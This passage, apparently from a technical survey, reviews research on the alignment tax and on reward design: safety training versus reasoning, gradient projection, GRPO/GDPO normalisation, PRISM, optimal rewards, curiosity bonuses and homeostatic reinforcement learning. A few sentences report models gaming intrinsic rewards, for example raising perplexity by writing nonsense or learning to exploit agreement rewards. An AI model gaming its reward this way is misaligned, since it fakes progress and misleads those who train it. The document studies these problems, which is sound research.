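*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This measured cost includes any loss caused by poor training. It also doesn't account for how safe the model became, which makes two methods hard to compare. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) instead measures the capability lost when a model is trained to a fixed safety target. That is closer to the performance lost by requiring a minimum *q*, although it still depends on the training method.

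*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows how much the result can vary by comparing test scores at alignment-strength settings of 0 and 2.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The same method lowered the mathematics score by 2.3 points in one model and 16.7 in the other, while truthfulness improved in both. Model size also seems to matter. In earlier work that Canale reviews, training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved the test scores of models with 13 and 52 billion.

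*Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training lowered reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training on DirectRefusal, a set of short refusals, made the models safer than training on SafeChain, a set of longer reasoned answers, but it also lowered their reasoning accuracy more. On this evidence alone, there seems to be a trade-off between safety and reasoning.

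Later work suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. Developers usually take their safety examples from another model or from human writers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote two sets of such examples to resemble what the model being trained would write. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher with the rewritten DirectRefusal set and 21.2 per cent higher with the rewritten R1-ACT set than after ordinary training on the originals, and the models stayed as safe. The more the examples differed from the model's own writing, the more its reasoning declined. Part of the original loss therefore came from training on unfamiliar text.

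The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and concludes that the studies don't justify assuming an unavoidable loss. That seems right, but they don't justify assuming the tax is zero either, especially for demanding safety targets.

### Updates that undo each other

Safety training can damage reasoning partly because a neural network uses the same parameters for both. Each training step moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that most improves the current objective. If the direction for safety partly opposes the direction for reasoning, each safety step makes the model's reasoning slightly worse.

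Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, calculate the size of this effect. Write g_r for the direction that improves reasoning, g_s for the direction that improves safety and η for the step size. For small steps, moving the parameters by a vector d changes reasoning performance by about g_r · d, the inner product of the two vectors. Adding a safety update of ηg_s therefore lowers reasoning performance by about

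−η (g_s · g_r)

A safety update lowers reasoning performance if the inner product of the reasoning gradient g_r and the safety gradient g_s is negative, and raises it if the inner product is positive. Suppose a network has two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0), g_s = (−0.6, 0.8) and a learning rate of η = 0.01. The inner product is −0.6, so each safety update lowers reasoning performance by 0.006 units.

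Their remedy, gradient projection, removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning. When the inner product is negative, they replace g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

In the example, this gives (0, 0.8). To a first approximation, the update no longer harms reasoning, and safety still improves at 64 per cent of its original rate. To keep that rate high, the method also uses reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with the safety update.

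Projection can't remove a conflict that is built into the system. If g_s were (−1, 0), the exact opposite of g_r, the projected update would be zero and safety training would stop. The two directions oppose each other in this way on the Pareto front, where neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. Projection then preserves reasoning but prevents further gains in safety.

Sun and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and report better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of general reasoning. However, they measure any overall loss of performance against the original model, and their method also trains on mathematics and coding problems. This extra training could hide a loss, since a model trained on reasoning for the whole run might have become better at it.

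### Rewards that disappear in a sum

Conflicts can also arise before the update, when a training method combines several rewards into one number. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, generates a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. If there are several rewards, the score is usually their sum. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely.

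Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this order loses information. Suppose a group has two answers. Each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format, and the first earns nothing.

| Second answer | Totals | Add, then normalise | Normalise each reward, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns one point | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Earns both points | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

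In the second row, the totals are twice as far apart, but the standard deviation is also twice as large, so dividing by it removes the difference. GRPO therefore reinforces an answer that satisfies one reward as strongly as an answer that satisfies both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so an answer that satisfies both has twice the advantage of an answer that satisfies only one.

Normalising each reward separately can still lose differences between answers. Liu and colleagues give a case in which three answers score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. GDPO gives non-zero values for each reward, but with equal weights they cancel when it adds them. GDPO learns from this group only if one reward has more weight than the other.

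Skipping the division by the standard deviation separates the two cases in the table when there are two answers. In a test where models had to call software tools correctly, models trained this way matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the required format.

On the AIME mathematics competition, where the second reward was for short answers, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 per cent for one small model and 2.3 per cent for another. A larger share of its answers were also short. Since both objectives improved, some of the performance lost under GRPO was avoidable.

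Adding rewards also favours whichever reward varies more. Suppose two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1 within a group. Their correlations with the sum are 0.97 and 0.24, so training mostly follows the first. Normalising each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71. *MER-R1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model that recognises people's emotions. The two rewards are recall, the share of the true emotions that the model names, and precision, the share of the named emotions that are true. The usual combined score favours the one that varies more relative to the square of its mean, while separate normalisation makes their correlations with the advantage equal.

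Equal influence is not always desirable, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial difference in length count as much as a large difference in quality. Liu and colleagues also found that a much easier reward can dominate training even when it has a lower weight. They had more success giving the easy reward only when the harder one reached a threshold, for example rewarding a short answer only if it was correct.

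In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an independent test by training a model to find and use software tools, once with summed rewards and once with the same rewards normalised separately. On one benchmark, separate normalisation raised the success rate from 47.0 to 49.7 per cent but lowered the share of the reference tools that the model used from 46.5 to 42.5 per cent. On another, it raised the success rate from 14 to 24 per cent, a gain of only five tasks out of 50. Since one score rose and another fell on the first benchmark, this looks less like a pure improvement than the AIME result.

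### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Even with separate normalisation, all the rewards end up in a single update to a single policy. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that this forces a compromise that serves every reward badly. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate sub-policy for each reward and combines them when the model writes an answer:

1. For each reward, PRISM trains a positive sub-policy on that reward alone.
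2. It trains one negative sub-policy to produce answers that fail on at least one reward.
3. All the sub-policies share one language model, the backbone. Each has its own prefix, a short learned input that switches the backbone to that sub-policy. The positive sub-policies train the backbone as well as their prefixes. The negative one trains only its prefix, so bad answers do not alter the shared model.
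4. To choose the next word, or piece of a word, each sub-policy gives every candidate a score. PRISM adds up the positive sub-policies' scores with chosen weights and subtracts a multiple of the negative one's.
5. The combined policy writes the answers for the next round of training.

With three rewards the combined score is

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ − γz₋

where z₋ is the negative sub-policy's score and the weights satisfy α₁ + α₂ + α₃ − γ = 1. The formula has a theoretical basis. If a policy should earn a high reward R without moving too far from the current policy, the best solution multiplies the current probability of each answer by exp(ηR), where η now sets how far the policy may move. Multiplying several such policies together, each raised to the power of its weight, adds up their weighted rewards in the exponent. So policies that each learned one reward can be combined into the best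 policy for a weighted sum. This is exact for whole answers and perfectly trained sub-policies. PRISM combines scores one word at a time, which is an approximation.

Designers can also change the weights after training. In a tool-calling test, Liang and colleagues gave one reward a weight of 0.55 and each of the others 0.25. The model was most accurate when correctness had the largest weight, and followed the format best when format had the largest weight.

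The experiments compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO, one that added the rewards and one that multiplied them. On science questions, the overall score is the average of accuracy, correct format and the share of answers with both. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 and the best alternative 45.0. Most of this gain came from format. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, correct format rose from 26 per cent with GDPO to 81 per cent with PRISM, and accuracy rose from 28 to 33 per cent. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the overall scores were almost the same, 69.3 and 68.7.

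For a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the paper reports an overall score of 71.3 for PRISM, 8.0 points above the comparison score of 63.3. But the 71.3 does not match PRISM's component scores, which average 65.9 when calculated in the same way as the other results. This reduces the gain to 2.6 points.

Results on the other tests were mixed. In tool calling, PRISM was slightly better than GDPO on format and on one of two accuracy measures, and slightly worse on the other. In tests of helpfulness and safety, it beat the best alternative on both scores, by at most 0.16 points. Every method left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct less accurate on GPQA than before training, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points with PRISM and by at least 4.0 with the others.

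In the most direct test of the tax, researchers varied the number of rewards in tool calling. When they added format and length rewards to the correctness reward, correctness barely changed with PRISM but fell with GDPO and with multiplied rewards. Summing the rewards kept correctness fairly stable but did much worse on format and length. All methods trained for 6,000 steps. PRISM had nearly converged after 3,000, but the others had not finished converging, so longer training might have closed some of the gap. Each PRISM step also took more computation, because with three rewards PRISM runs four sub-policies for every word.

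Conflicts can still arise inside PRISM because every positive sub-policy updates the same backbone. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive sub-policies with a shared one, tool-calling accuracy fell from 36.2 to 34.4 per cent and correct formatting from 95.2 to 94.0 per cent. Separation helped in this test, but less than one might expect from the main results.

### Representations too coarse for both goals

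Better training can't help an agent that can't represent a good policy. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues studied this in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (2025) by limiting how much information about its situation an agent can use. The agent's goals in their study are parts of one task, but the reasoning also applies if one of the goals is an internal objective.

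In the simplest example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells, two of which contain rewards. If both rewards are to the right, the agent can collect them by always moving right, and needs no information about where it is. If there is one on each side, it has to collect one and then turn back. Choosing between two directions takes one bit of information. An agent with less capacity has to keep to one direction and misses the other reward, although nothing in the environment prevents it from collecting both.

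The two-state parcel robot has a similar problem if it can neither read its battery nor remember its past actions, because it must then use the same action probabilities whether the battery is high or low. Starting from a high battery with γ = 0.9, its best policy is to deliver about nine times in ten, for an expected return of about 5.15. With a one-bit reading of high or low, it could achieve 6.90.

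To study larger cases, Turner and colleagues treat the agent's view of the world as a compressed version of the real state. The capacity R is the number of bits about the real state that the compression may keep. The distortion D(R) is the smallest average KL divergence between the optimal policy and a policy that sees only the compressed state. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the loss in return is at most

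√D(R) / (√2 (1 − γ)²)

The bound is zero when the agent can copy the optimal policy exactly, but otherwise it can be very loose. With D(R) = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 10, which is already the highest possible return.

They then computed the best compressed policies for a three-by-three grid. The agent started in the centre, and a goal appeared in one of two known places. When the goals were at opposite edges, one bit of information was almost enough for perfect behaviour, because the agent only had to know whether to go up or down. Below one bit, performance collapsed. With goals in adjacent corners, the perfect policy needed more information, but a low-capacity agent did better than with opposite edges, because some moves brought it closer to both goals.

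At low capacity, the best policy favoured a goal that was closer or more frequent. If the two goals were equally attractive, it moved towards each with probability one half, so low capacity did not always make the agent specialise.

The trade-off in this model comes from a mismatch between representation and environment. Compression is harmful only when it merges situations that need different actions. Longer training would not remove the trade-off, because these are already the best policies for each capacity. But it is not built into the task either, since an agent with a richer representation would avoid it. The smaller alignment tax in larger language models fits this account, though larger models differ in many other ways.

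### Flexible computation and its small gains

An agent might manage with limited resources by using them only where they matter. Computation is a natural example, because limiting it saves power in a battery-powered robot. Here *q* could be minus the number of computing steps per decision.

*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) proves that adapting the number of steps to the situation can improve this trade-off. Suppose a share ε of situations are hard and need K steps, while the rest need only one. An ideal agent uses b = 1 + ε(K − 1) steps on average and loses no performance. Any schedule that ignores the situation and uses the same average number of steps loses at least εΔ(1 − b/K), where Δ sets how much performance is lost by stopping early in a hard situation. With ε = 0.2 and K = 8, the ideal agent averages 2.4 steps, and any schedule that ignores the situation but has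 the same average loses at least 0.14Δ.

An ideal agent knows which situations are hard, but a real one has to learn to recognize them. Salla and Stepputtis trained policies that process each observation up to eight times and learn when to stop and act, with a penalty for each extra step. On twelve tasks, they compared these policies with ones that use a fixed number of steps. The table shows six of the tasks, with the best fixed policy under any limit up to eight steps.

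| Task | Flexible | Best fixed (step limit) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 0.5209 | 0.5095 (4) | +0.0114 |
| StackCube | 0.4579 | 0.4508 (4) | +0.0071 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.9348 | 0.9329 (8) | +0.0019 |
| PickCube | 0.4926 | 0.4911 (4) | +0.0015 |
| FourRooms | 0.9514 | 0.9730 (8) | −0.0216 |
| RareEvent | 0.5918 | 0.6338 (1) | −0.0420 |

Across the twelve tasks, the flexible policies led on seven, tied on one and trailed on four, but only three of the leads were statistically significant. The flexible policies saved computation, averaging 3.3 steps per decision, and on four control and robotics tasks they cut decision time by 31 to 44 per cent compared with always using eight steps. But a well-chosen fixed number of steps could save much of that computation too. On PickCube, the flexible policy averaged 3.47 steps and earned almost the same reward as a policy with a fixed limit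 of four.

The experiments don't isolate the benefit of choosing when to compute. In the main test of adaptive stopping, policies with it scored 0.472 on PickCube and policies without it scored 0.421, but the adaptive policies also used an average of 3.6 steps, compared with one for the others. A separately trained policy with a fixed limit of four steps scored 0.491.

A better allocation of steps may be possible. A reference policy that used the simulator's estimates of difficulty to set its number of steps scored 0.676 on PickCube. An ordinary agent doesn't have those estimates, so it may not be able to achieve all of that advantage.

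On FourRooms, a navigation task in a small grid of rooms, at least part of the loss clearly comes from training. In all twenty settings of the training weights that Salla and Stepputtis tried, the flexible policy trailed a fixed policy with the same average number of steps by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. A flexible policy could match a fixed one by always stopping at the same step, but training did not produce that policy.

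## When does an internal objective improve task performance?

An internal objective can raise task performance only if the agent would otherwise fall short of the best policy its system allows, for example because its learning time, memory or planning ability is limited. A reward for something other than the task can sometimes make up for one of these limits.

If the two-state parcel robot plans only one step ahead, it never recharges, as with γ = 0, because delivering on a low battery earns 0.2 more reward at the next step than recharging. Its long-run return from a high battery is then 5.07 instead of 6.90. If the designers add a reward of 0.5 for each recharge, the robot recharges when its battery is low and delivers when it is high, which is the best policy for the task, even though it still plans only one step ahead. Any bonus between 0.2 and 1 has this effect. With a bonus above 1,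 recharging earns more reward than delivering even on a high battery, so the robot never leaves the charger.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the general version of this design problem, which researchers call the optimal reward problem. It separates two rewards that designers normally treat as one. The task reward measures how well the agent serves the designer's goal. The agent's own reward, R, is the one it learns from or plans with. The designer looks for

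R* = the R in the search set with the highest *p*(R)

where *p*(R) is the expected task performance of a particular agent, in a particular environment, when it pursues R. As Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, R* is at least as good as the task reward, provided that the task reward is in the search set.

For an agent without limits, R* is no better than the task reward either. Such an agent finds the best policy for any reward, so the task reward already leads it to the highest *p* that any policy can reach. A different reward therefore helps only because of the agent's limits, and the benefit should shrink as the designer removes them.

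Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to animals, with reproductive success in place of the task and evolution in place of the designer. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to food. On this account, exploring is rewarding in itself because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

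### A forager with a poor memory

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird that lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. There is always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

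In one experiment, the bird can see a worm only when it is standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. It learns a model of how its observations follow one another and plans ahead with that model. The researchers gave it a weighted sum of two rewards. One is 1 for eating a worm. The other depends on c, the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation:

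recency reward = 1 − 1/c

An action earns 0 if the bird last took it one step ago, and 0.99 if the bird last took it 100 steps ago. The researchers searched for the best weights by simulating the bird with many candidate weights, then measured the results over 200,000 steps and averaged them over 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
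| Best mix of eating and recency | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

With the eating reward alone, the bird ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than it would have eaten by acting at random. It probably kept returning to where it had once found food, since its model gave it no reason to expect food anywhere else. The best mix weighted the recency reward almost seven times as heavily as the eating reward. This led the bird to visit corridors it had neglected, and it ate about 65 per cent as many worms as an agent that remembered where it had looked.

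Some of this gain comes from extra memory. To calculate the recency reward, the program has to store when the bird last took each action, and a bird rewarded only for eating has no such record. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can be a simple way to give an agent information it lacks, as well as to redirect it.

Another experiment avoids part of this problem by letting the bird see the worm from anywhere but limiting how far ahead it plans. The bird never needs to look more than eight steps ahead to find food, so when it planned eight steps it acted optimally with the eating reward, and no other reward did better. When it planned zero steps, it acted at random whatever its reward. For planning depths between zero and eight, the recency reward helped, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning would have.

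The best reward depends on the agent's limitation. Sorg and colleagues also placed a bird in a world with a dark room, where its location sensor couldn't tell two positions apart. With the eating reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side. The best reward penalised visits to places where the bird's model made errors, so the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 13.8, close to the 90.3 possible without using the room.

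### Too little time to learn

Sorg gives an example in which the best reward contradicts the designer's preferences. An agent on a six-by-six grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a pond as bait for a fish, worth 1. The agent easily learns about worms but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, Sorg searched for the rewards for eating worms and fish that led to the highest total value.

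For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn fishing but not to benefit from it. The best reward function in this range gives a high reward for worms and a penalty for fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward function rewards fish and penalises worms, because eating the bait interrupts fishing. Agents rewarded according to the designer's own values, plus the best constant, switched to fishing only when they had about 40,000 steps. Even with longer lifetimes, they scored about 450 units of value below agents with the best reward function, because they learned to fish more slowly.

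The reward that suits a lifetime of 25,000 steps would be a poor choice for a longer one, because it would keep the agent eating worms long after fishing had become worthwhile.

Searching for rewards by brute force, as in these experiments, is practical only in small simulated worlds. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) adjust the reward by gradient methods. An inner loop trains the agent on a mixture of the task reward and the designer's extra reward. An outer loop evaluates the policy by the task reward alone and adjusts the mixture, so it can reduce the weight of a harmful extra reward to zero. Gupta and colleagues also prove that a suitable reward can correct a flaw in the learning algorithm itself. Many popular algorithms leave a discount factor out of their updates, which can lead to a worse policy, but with a suitable reward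 and discount factor, the flawed update equals the correct one.

### Curiosity as a help and a distraction

A more common limit, which curiosity bonuses address, is that an agent can't learn from a task reward it has never received. If the only reward is at the far end of a corridor of 100 cells, an agent that steps left or right at random takes about 10,000 steps on average to first reach it. An agent that prefers cells it hasn't visited takes 100.

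One widely used bonus is random network distillation (RND). A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The agent receives the prediction error as a bonus, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition. RND greatly improved scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players must do many things right before scoring any points.

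When the task reward is easy to find, the same bonus can distract the agent. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a small world with two corridors. The agent receives a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a particular spot in the top corridor. The bottom corridor contains dots that move to new random positions at the start of each attempt, so they never become entirely familiar. An agent trained on the sum of task reward and RND bonus tended to explore the bottom corridor. Over five training runs, it received less task reward on average than an agent with no bonus.

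A smaller bonus would distract the agent less, but it would also help less in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*. Designers usually don't know in advance whether a bonus will help or distract the agent in their task, and the best weight for the bonus may change during training.

### Making curiosity answer to the task

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight automatically. It maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Since nobody knows how much that best policy would earn, EIPO trains a second policy as a stand-in:

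1. EIPO keeps two policies. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, and the mixed policy learns from (1 + α) × task reward + bonus. The multiplier α is never negative, and a larger α makes the bonus matter less.
2. In one phase, the task policy acts, and the program uses its experience to improve the mixed policy.
3. When this stops producing improvement, the policies swap places. The mixed policy acts, and its experience trains the task policy, which can then learn from rewards that curiosity uncovered.
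4. At the end of each phase that trains the mixed policy, the program estimates how much task reward each policy earns and updates the multiplier, with step size β:

α ← α − β × (mixed policy's task return − task policy's task return)

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.05, and the mixed policy earns 6 while the task policy earns 10. Then α rises to 1.2, and the weight on the task reward rises from 2 to 2.2. If the mixed policy later earns 14 and the task policy still earns 10, α falls back to 1, which restores the curiosity reward's earlier relative weight.

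Each policy learns from the other's experience, which works only while the two behave similarly. The program therefore limits how much their behavior can diverge in each update.

If EIPO could solve its problem exactly, the bonus would only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. This is the tie-breaking rule from the parcel robot's table, so any improvement in task performance comes from better learning. In practice, the guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests, because the mixed policy only has to match the stand-in. When task rewards are rare, the stand-in may earn almost nothing, so the constraint barely limits curiosity, which is useful early in training, when the agent still has to find the reward.

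In the two-corridor world, α fell until the agent began to find the task reward, between 500,000 and a million steps, and then rose. Agents trained with EIPO earned slightly more than agents trained on the task reward alone, possibly because some agents without a bonus never found the top spot.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games. Their main measure was the probability that one method outscores another, averaged over games. RND with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of outscoring training without a bonus, so its gains on some games came with losses on others. For EIPO the probability was 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

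This measure ignores the size of each win. On the games where RND already helped, EIPO's average score was 436 times that of training without a bonus, compared with 385 for RND, but EIPO's confidence interval ran from 109 to 875. EIPO seems to have prevented the distraction on easier games while keeping the gains on harder ones, but the evidence that it improved on RND in the harder games is weak. Its gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity bonus.

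### Later tests on robots

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), two of whom helped create EIPO, tested it again on 29 simulated robot tasks in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. The second reward in these tasks is a heuristic that gives the robot hints, such as a reward for moving its hand closer to an object. EIPO beat training on the task reward alone but did not beat training on the heuristic alone. Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, did no better than training on the task reward alone.

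The likely reason is that EIPO's constraint was too easy to satisfy. The mixed policy only had to match a policy trained on the task reward alone, and robots trained that way often learned little. Lee and colleagues' replacement, HEPO, requires the mixed policy to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained on the heuristic alone. Averaged over the tasks, HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating the heuristic-only policy.

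HEPO helped most when the heuristic was poor. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded it for moving away. Training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94, where 1 is the result of training on the benchmark's own carefully designed heuristic. However, HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task, even in theory, while EIPO's constraint would guarantee this if its task policy became optimal.

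*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) separates intrinsic rewards from the task reward more strictly. The method trains several exploratory policies, each on a different intrinsic reward. It calculates how changes to these policies would affect the task reward, and uses only that information to update the policy it will deploy. The intrinsic rewards therefore guide exploration without becoming part of the deployed policy's objective.

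### Curiosity in language models

Language models often train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can settle too early on one way of solving them. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds two curiosity bonuses to this reward. One grows with the answer's perplexity, which is higher when the model gave the answer a lower probability. The other grows with the disagreement between several estimates of the answer's value. The paper's analysis indicates that the perplexity bonus penalises confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers.

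A model can also raise its perplexity by writing nonsense, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns. Measures that cover a whole chain of reasoning are harder to inflate this way, but the survey leaves open whether they capture useful novelty. *Count Counts* (2025) deals with the problem partly by filtering. In mathematics problems without software tools, for example, it gives no bonus for program code, which may be novel but is irrelevant. It also scales the bonus down so that it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

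Other researchers have replaced the correctness reward with an internal one, in the hope of training models without answer keys. The usual internal reward here favours certainty, not surprise. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why this works at first and then fails. If the majority answer has probability m, then fully optimising the reward in one round changes it to

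m × e^(1/β) / (m × e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

where β now sets how strongly the method resists changes to the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and 93 per cent in three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on this reward and tested it on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Early on, the model matched or beat one trained with the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Changing the training settings delayed the decline, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewarding confidence directly failed in other ways. Some models gave very short answers, and others repeated themselves. When the researchers trained on 25 problems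 one at a time with such a reward, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

Agreement is useful at the start because a model's common answers are more often right than its rare ones. Training on agreement gradually destroys this signal, since a model that always gives the same answer has perfect agreement whether that answer is right or wrong. However, He et al. found lasting gains when they trained on small, specialised sets of problems. More broadly, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that intrinsic rewards usually can't beat rewards for true correctness, and that they tend to reduce the variety of a model's answers or teach it to exploit the reward.

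### How long the reward should last

How long a helpful reward should last depends on the limitation it corrects. The foraging bird's memory never improves and the worms keep moving, so it should keep checking neglected corridors forever. If an agent's only limitation is that it doesn't yet know its surroundings, the bonus should shrink as it learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends bonuses that respond only to what the agent can still learn, which fade once the agent understands how its surroundings work. A bonus that also responds to randomness in the environment can persist when there is nothing left to learn, as with the moving dots in the bottom corridor.

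Designers can also fade the bonus on a schedule. *ICPO* (2025) compared four schedules for an intrinsic bonus in language-model training. The best one increased the bonus gradually at the start and then reduced it, because a large bonus from the first step pushed the model in unhelpful directions. But designers who use a schedule have to guess when the limit will stop mattering. On Atari, EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded at the same rate in every game. In the game *Carnival*, EIPO increased the influence of curiosity late in training, and the score jumped at the same time.

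An internal objective therefore improves task performance if it corrects a specific limitation of the agent, and if its influence fades or is constrained once that limitation no longer matters.

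## Does giving each need its own module remove the conflict?

An agent with several needs may learn to balance them more easily if each need has its own module. But the modules share one body, and a robot can't be at the charger and at a customer's door at the same time. Separate modules can therefore reduce the harm from imperfect learning, but they can't remove a conflict that comes from the body and its surroundings.

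### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by its effect on the body. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive D falls, where D is the distance of internal variables, such as blood glucose or temperature, from their preferred values, or setpoints:

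reward = D(before) − D(after)

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings glucose closer to the setpoint, but the same food has a negative reward for a full animal.

To see what an agent with this reward will do, write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ is subtracted once in full and added back multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂, and so on. Therefore

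total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so if γ is below 1, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are then the same objective. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, and the same algebra works for an agent that runs forever if its drive is bounded.

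The result depends on discounting. Suppose the parcel robot's preferred charge is 60 per cent and its reading is 50, so its drive is 10. It can recharge to 60 at once and stay there, or make a delivery first, so that the drive rises to 20 before falling to 10 and then 0. With γ = 0.9, recharging at once earns 10 and delivering first earns −10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. With γ = 1, both earn 10, because the later falls in the drive fully make up for the earlier rise. An agent that doesn't discount would have no reason to avoid even a detour that endangered its survival. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards.

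Drive reduction is closely related to potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the potential is minus the drive D, the shaping term is D(before) − γD(after). Drive reduction equals this term minus (1 − γ)D(after), so only the penalty on the remaining drive affects which policy is best. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is a hundredth of the remaining drive and may be hard for a learner to detect among the much larger rewards for changes in drive.

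Keramati and Gutkin say that their results hold for any form of discounting, but the exact match needs the exponential form used here. With hyperbolic discounting, successive rewards can have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The same rearrangement then gives the later drives weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which shrink faster than the reward weights. The agent still avoids deviations, but it gives relatively more weight to the near future than an agent that minimised drives with the original weights.

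### Short-term deviations and added rewards

The best policy sometimes increases the drive temporarily. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing. They also learned to warm up in advance, because a small early deviation prevented a larger one.

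One need may also have to give way to another. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, which raises body temperature above normal but helps the immune system recover. A module that regulated only temperature would treat the fever only as a loss.

Adding any other reward breaks the match between reward and stability. Keramati and Gutkin show this with a model of overeating. Suppose the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, each portion of food raises the internal variable by K, and tasty food earns an extra reward T. The agent then behaves exactly as if its setpoint were higher by

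T / (2K)

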